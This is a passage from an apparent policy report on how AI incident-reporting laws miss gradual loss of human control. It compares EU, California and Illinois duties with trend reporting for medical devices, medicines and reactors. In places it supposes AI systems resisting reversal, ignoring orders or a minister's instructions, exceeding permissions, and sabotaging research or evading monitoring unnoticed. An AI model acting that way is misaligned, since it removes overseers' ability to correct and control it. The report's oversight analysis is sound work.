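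Christiano doubts that there would be a "discrete point" at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a time, and the changes would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that people could not reverse course later because the AI systems, which he compared to 100 billion employees, would by then be much more powerful than humans and would not want the change reversed.

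The second half of the essay, which describes a sudden breakdown, says that governments may not act until they have had a clear warning, and that there may be no medium-sized failure to provide one if people are good at stopping small failures early. Laws that require reports only for serious harm rely on those medium-sized failures.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse, both of which involve an event. In the "decisive" one, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions weaken markets, institutions and public trust until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. She compares the accumulative path to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

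Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake images and videos have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, hackers can enter homes through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and distrust and domestic crises keep governments from responding together.

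Event triggers would probably cover the cyberattack. The EU sets a two-day reporting deadline for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the attack could meet SB 53's catastrophe clause if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. But the report would come after the years in which governments could have prevented the collapse, and it would explain the power failure without explaining why society could not cope with it.

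*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states have broadly served people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems could not function without people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence would end. Deliberate steering would also weaken, since a strike would achieve little if the employer could replace the strikers with software.

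They apply the argument to three areas:

- In the economy, wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Most production therefore pays people and responds to what they buy. If AI did most of the work, less income would reach people, and their choices would guide less of what companies produce.
- In culture, harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear. AI systems that write, select and exchange content could keep such ideas going.
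- In politics, governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect, and automated police would not refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "absolute" disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from "relative" disempowerment, in which they stay prosperous but gradually lose influence. The relative form is harder for a reporting law to cover because it may never produce a victim.

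It would also be a mistake to call every kind of reliance on AI a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence on AI alone does not qualify.

### A benefits agency that hands over its decisions

Suppose a public agency with 50 offices decides disability benefits for a million people a year. Over ten years it hands these decisions to AI, a few offices at a time. It buys systems from four suppliers, each of which builds on a different company's frontier model. The handover starts after the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, and those rules cover systems that decide on public benefits. Parliament authorises each step, as EU data-protection law generally requires for fully automated decisions of this kind.

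The agency has ordinary reasons for doing this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can work without breaks, apply rules more consistently than officials and cost less in the long run. The table applies to each step the EU's definition of a serious incident and, as if the agency were in one of those states, the definition of a critical safety incident shared by California, New York and Illinois.

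| Year | What happens | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI drafts decisions in five offices, and officers check and sign them | No. The system works and causes no harm | No, for the same reason |
| 3 | AI approves simple claims in all 50 offices, and officers check every refusal | No. The change is lawful and people get their money sooner | No. A lawful change of procedure is not one of the four incidents |
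| 5 | AI also refuses claims, and it underpays one person in 20 by €10 a month | Possibly, if the errors seriously breach fundamental rights on a large scale, for example by falling mostly on one ethnic group. Otherwise each loss is too small | No. There is no injury, and the total is far below $1 billion |
| 6 | A woman dies after the system wrongly stops her payments | Yes, if she would probably have lived without the error | No. Nobody stole or altered the model, and it did not escape control |
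| 8 | AI decides appeals, and the agency stops training new officers | No. A staffing decision is not a malfunction | No. The agency chose it |
| 10 | AI drafts the agency's rules and advises the minister, and no staff remain who could do the work without it | No. None of the four outcomes has occurred | No. Nothing has happened that counts as an incident |

The underpayments in year 5 cost 50,000 people €120 each, or €6 million a year. Few would hire a lawyer over €120, and many would not notice the loss. Even if a court treated all the underpayments as a single incident under SB 53, they would take well over a century to reach $1 billion.

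None of the four suppliers is responsible for the handover. Each sees only its own share of the decisions, and each delivered what the agency ordered. In the EU, the agency must report only serious incidents, and its decision to stop training officers isn't one. In the three states, the duty to report falls on the developer of the underlying model, who may not know that the agency is using the model.

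By year 10 the agency may well be breaking the AI Act's rule on human oversight, and a visiting inspector could act on that. But poor oversight alone would not require an incident report, as it did not for the company whose reviewers fell behind its agent.

Of these steps, only the woman's death clearly could require a report in the EU. The system's supplier would then have to investigate and correct the fault, which is the purpose of the law, and other claimants would be safer. The correction would also make the system more reliable, which would give the agency a better reason to continue the handover. The report would not prompt anyone to ask whether officers could still overrule the system.

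*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence. An institution comes to see human judgement as slow and costly, so it delegates more. Its staff lose the ability to do the work, and eventually nobody can contest the decisions. The paper argues for this sequence without data, and the last step is the weakest. In year 10 the agency could still recruit and train new officers, though this might take years, during which a million people would need their payments. The loss of control would meet the stricter test of permanent disempowerment only if the people needed to reverse it, such as Parliament's advisers, the courts and the training colleges, had become just as dependent.

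Even an open refusal might not be reportable. Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order that their automated forces ignore. If the minister ordered a change to the benefit rules and the system refused, the refusal would at least happen on an identifiable date. But neither the EU nor California would require a report unless harm followed or California's deception clause applied.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

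Nobody has measured a society-wide loss of human influence in this sense, but one study has looked for something related in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers list Anthropic as their employer, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

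The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for these effects. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

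| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user had adopted someone else's value judgement | None found |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |

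Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal matters, occurring in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

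These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. The true number of people affected could be higher, because they analyzed each conversation separately and people do not always return to say that they regret something. The data cover only Claude, so the number could be higher or lower on other services.

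To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Claude's behaviour might have changed, but users might also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models might have drawn fewer ratings about simple mistakes. Signs of actual disempowerment rose over the summer and then fell.

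Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. The December sample contained no such cases, but the rated conversations included some, and those users often expressed regret. A company that waited for complaints would hear about the regretted messages but seldom about the false beliefs.

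The EU's rule for general-purpose models might require a report if a conversation contributed to a suicide, but it would not require one if the rate of false beliefs doubled, because that could happen without any single conversation causing serious harm. Anthropic's researchers could see the rise because they had the data and chose to look.

The study gives limited support to the larger argument. Sharma and colleagues describe loss of control across society as more permanent and structural than what they measured. They suggest the two could be linked because people working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work reflected the assistant's values more than the person's, much of the economy could drift away from human values before AI worked independently. The study did not test this. The researchers also caution that losing a skill is not always disempowering,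 as when people rely on satellite navigation instead of the stars.

### Would people notice and resist?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed a gradual loss of control might still fail to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, those people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

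Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this reply inadequate. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as driving events while people look on. In his view, their feedback loops always make matters worse, and they say little about feedback that slows or reverses a change. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, since the EU's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would shape it differently.

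Jedlička is right that a scenario with only reinforcing feedback is not a forecast. His historical cases are less reassuring, because he concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which could make a handover harder to reverse. Differences between countries would protect people only if the cautious ones could keep up, which Christiano doubts, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Whether cautious countries could keep up depends on how large an advantage automation gives, which nobody knows yet.

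Resistance also depends on what people can see. Weavers could see the looms, but a claimant at the benefits agency might learn only that AI had helped decide her case, not how many decisions an officer still checked or whether that number was falling. If preventing a gradual loss of control depends on public resistance, as Jedlička's argument suggests, then information about the handover matters more.

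Kasirzadeh answers two other objections to her account. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness explains how a crisis spreads but not why recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems, though she acknowledges they would need a lot of development.

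### Is incident reporting the wrong tool?

Incident reporting was designed for accidents, and one could argue that social change is better handled through labour statistics, competition law and elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, similarly concludes that for the kinds of disempowerment liability law cannot address, "the relevant prophylactics will be political", because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that gradual loss of control does not come from one agent and one defining event. Much of the response would therefore have to come later, in how society adopts AI and whether it meets the needs of people who lose their work.

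Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They class loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, but effects on jobs and human autonomy as "systemic risks". The EU's definition of a serious incident covers only the malfunction category.

The objection is largely right. California's emergency office could not act on a report that a benefits agency had stopped training officers, and it should not be able to. Voters may prefer quick decisions by software to slow ones by officials, and a law that treated every such choice as an incident would put regulators in charge of policy decisions that belong to elected governments.

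The alternatives also have gaps. Labour statistics would show that the agency employed fewer people, but not whether the remaining staff could overrule the system. Competition law deals with companies that gain or abuse market power, but the agency has four competing suppliers. Elections are the strongest remedy, because a new government could reverse the whole process. But voters would need to know about it, and how many appeals are read by a person is unlikely to decide an election.

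Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while governments became less responsive to voters. This claim is speculative. If it is wrong, people can still use politics to correct a handover of control that goes too far, provided they know about it. If it is right, they need to make the correction before governments become less responsive. Information is most useful early in either case, although Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

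A duty to publish information would interfere with public choices much less than a ban or an incident rule. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people still have, and a benefits agency could start with figures it already holds or could easily collect. Each year it could publish what share of refusals and appeals an officer decided, how often officers overruled the system, and how long the agency could keep paying people if it had to switch the system off. Parliament could require these figures without classifying anything as an incident.

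## What do existing duties to monitor and report periodically catch?

Some AI laws oblige companies to monitor their systems or report on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The best reply to criticism of event triggers is that these duties catch the gradual failures that the triggers miss. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53's yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a "continuous feedback loop". If that is right, a regulator could notice a gradual failure in routine reports long before anyone got hurt.

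Periodic reporting can catch a gradual failure only if the company measures the same thing each time and someone compares the result with earlier ones. Someone also has to be required to act when the result changes by a set amount, or a regulator may watch the problem grow without acting. If only the company sees the figures, nobody else can check how it interprets them.

### Monitoring in the EU

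Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out post-market monitoring. Throughout the system's life, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance, including data from customers, and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. It describes this work in a monitoring plan, kept in the technical file that regulators can inspect. Like the duty to report incidents, this one has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

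Article 72 applies before any harm occurs, so it covers more than the definition of a serious incident does. The provider also has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so later measurements can be compared with that figure. If the system stops complying with the Act, the provider must correct it, and must also tell the authorities if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

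But the provider mainly checks its own product, while a gradual loss of control may happen in the organisation that uses it. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. At the benefits agency in the previous section, each supplier could truthfully confirm every year that an officer was able to overrule its system, long after the agency had stopped training officers to know when they should.

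Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice commits signatories to monitoring their general-purpose models with systemic risk after release. They gather information about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, and use it to judge whether the model's risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, rewarding people who find flaws, and analyzing usage logs in ways that protect privacy.

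The AI Office sees some of this in the Model Report that a company submits when it releases a model. The company must update the report when new facts seriously undermine its argument that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, listing what has changed. This is the strongest periodic duty in any of these laws because officials can compare one report with the next. But a company can generally skip the six-month update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, even if many more people now rely on it.

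*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies a method for analysing the data. It also finds no agreement among researchers or regulators on how to compare AI incident data over time.

Their case study searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It found at least 2 such conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Six of the twelve matching reports for 2025 described individual people. Nearly all of the increase appears to come from a few reports that each covered many users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. A company's decision to publish a figure can therefore look like a sudden rise in harm.

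Without a set method, a company can also choose the more flattering of two accurate figures. The company in the first section, whose agent stepped outside its permissions twice in every million tasks, could report that rate each year and truthfully say it had not changed. Or it could report the monthly total, which rose 256-fold in two years.

Mengesha and colleagues would have it report both, because their method estimates harm and exposure separately. They then sort each problem into one of four categories, such as "Escalating", where both use and the rate of harm are growing. If the unauthorised acts counted as harm, the simplest version of the method would class the agent as "Mitigating", the category for growing use with a steady or falling rate of harm. That label would be misleading, since the staff could no longer review all the acts. Catching the problem would require a third figure,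 such as the share of acts reviewed.

### Summaries and reviews in California

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of its models. It is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Of California's duties, this one is the most likely to reveal a gradual loss of control inside an AI company, because it applies before a model's release and doesn't depend on an incident occurring.

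The law sets almost no requirements for what a summary must contain. The developer's published framework has to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but the developer decides what to measure. The duty covers "any" assessment, so a developer that made none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. A developer can also leave out changes that it does not connect to a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines, such as a fall in the share of code that people review.

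Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs companies to one portal for both incident reports and these summaries, and lists no required measurements. It repeats the legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by developers is necessary, but while the summaries are mandatory, nothing requires them to be standardised.

Few people will read companies' summaries of their risk assessments for internal models. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments, but according to the California Assembly, legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly lets Cal OES share incident reports and employees' warnings with the legislature and the governor, but that provision does not cover the summaries.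 Legislators, who would have to fix any problem described in the summaries, may therefore never hear about it.

Secrecy is well justified when a summary explains how a model might escape monitoring, since a thief or a hostile government could use that information. It is much harder to justify for a single figure, such as the percentage of flagged transcripts that staff read.

Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A company that finds nothing to change does not have to publish the review. The frameworks contain something close to a trend trigger, because each must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards that would follow. If a company promised to double its safety staff once AI led half of its research, it would have to do so or risk a penalty, but companies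 set these thresholds themselves and can change them.

Outsiders would also have trouble finding out that a company had crossed its own threshold. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026, Governor Newsom accepted part of this criticism by asking for recommendations on independent verification of the frameworks, CalMatters reported.

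*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. A fixed list of measurements could also go out of date within a year. That is a good reason to let companies explain risks in their own words, but California could still require a few figures alongside the explanation. The report concludes that the state needs better ways to assess companies' claims and will have to respond to the automation of AI research.

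From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor yearly totals of critical safety incidents. The totals will count the same kind of event each time, so readers can compare one report with the next, but the events are so rare that the comparison will reveal little. If companies together average one reportable incident a year and the underlying rate then doubles, there is about a 40% chance that the second year's total will be no higher than the first, assuming the incidents are independent. The reports also leave out the internal-use summaries, so a gradual change that appeared only in those summaries would not reach the legislature through them.

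### Audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit. This addresses ARI's complaint, since someone outside the company will check its claims without waiting for a scandal. An auditor who returns every year could also notice a change that staff have got used to. California's July 2025 draft included yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them.

The failures an audit catches depend on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the audit will miss a gradual loosening of that framework. The fifth section described a company whose policy went from reading one in ten flagged transcripts to one in 160 over four revisions. Such an auditor would find full compliance after every revision. To catch the change, the auditor would have to compare the current policy with the original and judge whether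 the difference mattered.

Auditors may also hesitate to criticise companies that can decline to hire them again. Rif Saurous of the research group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post. California's expert panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead.

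### Reports that companies publish voluntarily

Some of the most useful figures are not reported under any legal duty. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents doing about half a working day's work each day at the start of 2026 and nearly six eight-hour days' work each day later that year, according to Inc. Russia (2026), which describes a letter that the UK government's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister in November. Because both figures measure the same quantity, the roughly twelvefold rise is easy to understand. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means the models are improving. OpenAI suggested that perplexity could help in deciding how fast AI development should go.

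Companies choose which figures to publish and can stop publishing them at any time. Perplexity measures how capable models are, not how well people control them.

Companies may also change their measurements when a comparison would be most useful. Anthropic turned to a staff survey for its February 2026 Risk Report after Claude's abilities had exceeded what most of its tests could measure, and by September it was publishing an index of how much research Claude leads. Readers can follow the index from February on, but nobody can tell what value would lead Anthropic to rate the risk higher.

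The table compares all of these duties and reports.

| Duty or report | Same quantity each time? | Compared with the last period? | Does a set change oblige anyone to act? | Who can see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 monitoring (EU) | The provider chooses, apart from declared accuracy | Not required | No, only a breach of the Act does | The provider, and authorities that inspect the file |
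| Measure 3.5 monitoring (EU) | The company chooses | Not required | No, only findings that undermine its case for accepting the risks | The company, and partly the AI Office through Model Reports |
| Model Reports (EU) | No fixed figures | Partly, through the list of changes | Only at risk levels the company sets | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Internal-use summaries (California) | No | Not required | No | A few Cal OES staff |
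| Yearly framework reviews (California) | The law sets no figures | Changes need a justification, but the company need not review the trend | Only at thresholds the company sets | The public sees the framework and any material changes |
| Cal OES yearly reports | Yes, reviewed incidents | Possible from the second report | No | The legislature and the governor |
| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Depends on the audit standard | Depends on the audit standard | Unlikely if auditors check only the company's own framework | The company and its auditor, at least |
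| Companies' own risk reports | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if the company has committed to it | The public, apart from anything the company withholds |

Only Cal OES's yearly reports are certain to use a constant measure, and they count the kind of event that a gradual failure doesn't produce. None of the duties requires a response when change reaches a threshold set by someone other than the company.

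### A year of handing research to AI

Suppose that during 2028, when most of these duties will be in force, the share of a developer's research led by AI rises from 10% in January to 70% by December. The company sells a model it released in November 2027. From February it also uses a stronger model internally, which does much of the new research and goes on sale in October. Nothing goes wrong, and the company makes no false statements.

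Article 72 yields nothing, because the Act does not class AI research as a high-risk use.

In March, a company sends Cal OES a summary of its tests of whether its models could sabotage its research unnoticed, and rates the risk as low. By June the models have reached the top of those tests, so the company surveys its senior researchers, who also rate the risk as low. The company then tells Cal OES that it will report every six months because its assessments now take longer. Its December summary again rates the risk as low.

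At the end of the year, Cal OES has three accurate documents, but none of them includes the sevenfold rise in the share of research led by AI. An official could not tell whether "low" in December meant the same as "low" in March, because the company changed its method in between. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand the figures behind a summary. The company made no false statements, so the rule against them would not help.

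The AI Office is better placed, because the Code requires a Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop and oversee other models. But the company can probably skip the May update for the older model because that model has not changed, even though it is doing more of the research. The stronger model may need no report until its release in October, so the AI Office could learn of its role eight months late. Officials could request documents earlier, but they would first have to suspect that something had changed.

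The UK institute already warns in its letter that governments risk learning late what AI can do, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

The Illinois auditor confirms that the company followed its framework. If the framework sets no threshold for the share of research that AI leads, the auditor has no obvious reason to mention that share. Cal OES's next yearly report covers only incidents, so it also leaves out the handover of research to AI.

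SB 53 would allow a more open company to include the share in every summary. Cal OES could then track that company's share over time, but couldn't compare it with competitors that reported something else. Regulators could also learn of the rise from a company's blog. The UK institute's letter relied partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the figures on Claude's growing share of research, and much of that data came from the companies' own assessments.

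California's November recommendations would address this gap. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that companies would have to disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. In the example, Cal OES would get four quarterly figures to compare, even if the company changed its risk assessments. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research carefully, or companies could relabel the same work.

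## How do other safety fields act on trends?

Regulators of medical devices, medicines, nuclear reactors and farm aid already respond to gradual change. In each field, someone repeatedly measures the same thing and compares the result with a threshold set in advance. If the result crosses the threshold, a company or official must respond, though sometimes only by investigating further.

### Minor incidents with medical devices

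EU manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents individually, much as AI providers will. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), also requires them to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects.

The increase must also be able to change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and to create a risk that the benefits do not justify. If the adhesive on a heart monitor starts to cause slightly more mild rashes, the manufacturer may reasonably conclude that the monitor is still worth wearing and report nothing.

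The manufacturer must state in the device's technical file how often it expects each kind of incident over a given period, and compare later figures with that number. A slow rise therefore shows up even when each year's change is small. But the manufacturer also chooses the expected number, the statistical method and the observation period, so setting a high number at the start makes a report less likely.

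The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, has drafted guidance on Article 88. *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) gives examples of events to count, such as skin irritation, nausea after the fitting of a contraceptive coil, and wrong cholesterol results from a laboratory machine because a chemical foams. Manufacturers should count these events worldwide, since one country may have too few to show a trend. They must then act to bring the rate back to an acceptable level, and national authorities can order further measures. Software that reads medical scans is a medical device, so Article 88 already applies to some AI.

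There is little evidence that the rule works. It took effect in May 2021, but the committee was still drafting basic guidance more than four years later. Switzerland has copied the EU's device rules into its own law. Its regulator, Swissmedic, received 7,134 reports of serious device incidents in 2025, 13% more than the year before, but its table of device figures lists no trend reports, so outsiders cannot see how often companies file them. Article 88 sets no deadline in days, and the draft guidance tells manufacturers to complete a preliminary analysis before reporting, which could take months.

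### How many incidents make a trend?

Suppose a manufacturer expects 2 rashes for every 10,000 skin patches and sells 100,000 patches a quarter. It should see about 20 rashes a quarter, but chance alone will produce 15 in some quarters and 26 in others. If the rashes occur independently, the manufacturer can keep the risk of a false alarm below 1% by reacting only when a quarter has 32 or more. The table compares this manufacturer with one that sells ten times as many patches.

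| | 100,000 patches a quarter | 1 million patches a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rashes expected | 20 | 200 |
| Rashes that set off the alarm | 32 | 235 |
| Chance of an alarm in one quarter if the rate rises by a tenth | 3% | 16% |
| Chance of an alarm in one quarter if the rate rises by half | 38% | Over 99% |

The smaller manufacturer will probably miss a 50% increase in any single quarter. It could instead count rashes over a whole year, which would catch that increase about 95% of the time with the same limit on false alarms, but patients would wait longer for the answer.

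False alarms also grow with the number of checks. A company that tests 100 products every quarter in this way will get about three false alarms a year even if nothing has changed. If it raises the alarm threshold to avoid them, it will miss more real increases.

The choice of baseline matters most when the change is slow. If the rash rate grows by 3% each quarter, comparing each quarter with the previous one will never reveal the increase. Comparing it with the figure in the technical file will usually reveal the increase within a few quarters, and after 14 quarters the rate will be about 50% above that figure.

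### Side effects of medicines

Medicines regulators often lack a reliable count of how many people took a drug, and doctors and patients report only some of the reactions. Regulators therefore pool reports about all drugs and look for any reaction that makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
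|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,990 | 494,010 | 499,000 |

Liver injury appears in 3% of the reports about drug X (30 ÷ 1,000) and in 1% of the reports about other drugs (4,990 ÷ 499,000). The proportional reporting ratio is 3% ÷ 1%, or 3. Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a widely used rule of thumb in 2001. It says a combination deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 40.

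Drug X has therefore produced a signal. This prompts experts to read the individual cases and look for other explanations, such as alcohol or a second drug. They may still conclude that the drug is harmless.

The method works without exposure figures, because the reports about other drugs serve as the comparison. But publicity can distort it. If a news story prompts 40 more patients on drug X to report liver injuries they would not otherwise have reported, the ratio jumps from 3 to about 6.7, although no more patients have been injured. The method can also miss a rise in every kind of reaction at once. If a manufacturing fault doubled all reactions to drug X, the database would hold 60 liver injuries in 2,000 reports, which is still 3%, so the ratio would barely move.

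Total counts are also hard to interpret. *Swissmedic Sees Spike in Adverse Event Reports for Third Straight Year* (Brennan, 2016) states that Swiss reports of suspected drug reactions grew by more than 30% from 2013 to 2015, mainly because companies submitted more of them. Swissmedic, the regulator, identified 26 signals, concerning 87 products, from the 2015 reports. In an interview conducted by the agency, a Swissmedic official said that medical device reports had increased more than tenfold in 15 years, which he attributed partly to stricter rules and an older population.

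Most reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% went unreported. Companies also submit most of the reports that regulators receive. Swissmedic received about 12,500 from companies in 2023, including follow-ups, compared with 2,100 directly from health professionals and 700 from patients, according to its *Highlighted Facts & Figures*. Under-reporting distorts the ratio when it affects some drugs or reactions more than others, which it usually does.

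Doctors are especially unlikely to report a drug reaction when the same condition is common among people not taking the drug. When an older patient with arthritis has a heart attack, few doctors blame the painkiller. The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for about five years when its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial showed that patients taking it had roughly twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Spontaneous reports are much better at exposing rare and unusual reactions than increases in common ones.

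### Unplanned shutdowns at nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades every commercial reactor on a set of performance indicators. One is the rate of unplanned scrams, which are unscheduled rapid shutdowns. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* defines this rate as the number of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters for every 7,000 hours in which the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction). A typical reactor runs for about 7,000 hours a year.

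| Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Colour | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 or fewer | Green | No additional oversight |
| More than 3.0 | White | Oversight may increase |
| More than 6.0 | Yellow | The NRC must take specific actions |
| More than 25.0 | Red | An unacceptable loss of safety margin |

A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 2.6 per 7,000 critical hours and stays green. With four scrams, its rate is 3.5 and it turns white. Three scrams in only 6,500 critical hours also make it white, at 3.2. Months out of service don't lower a plant's rate, because only critical hours count.

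The NRC set these lines in different ways. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, it drew the line between green and white where 95% of reactors had been on the good side in the past, and based the higher lines largely on calculated risk. That calculation isn't possible for every indicator. A critique on the NRC's website objects that a related indicator, for scrams with complications, only identifies outliers because nobody could connect it to the probability of core damage.

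The NRC combines the colours with its inspectors' findings, and a published table called the Action Matrix determines the response. A single white indicator normally brings a supplemental inspection, so the NRC and the plant's operator don't have to argue about whether a rate of 3.5 deserves attention. NRC staff review each plant continuously, every quarter, at mid-cycle and at the end of the year, and the agency publishes its annual assessment letters.

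In nuclear regulation, an event trigger also supplies data for tracking trends. Operators must notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of an unplanned scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) within hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the agency can check the figures operators submit each quarter against those notifications.

Counts of rare events are still a weak way to detect decline. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, records 69 scrams across the US fleet in 2013, the highest yearly figure since 2011. That was roughly 0.7 for each of the country's 100 or so reactors. At that rate, a reactor would have less than a 1% chance of reaching four scrams in a year. If its true rate tripled to 2.1, the chance would be only about one in six. The indicator therefore produces few false alarms but misses most reactors that have become moderately worse, which is one reason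 the NRC also needs inspectors.

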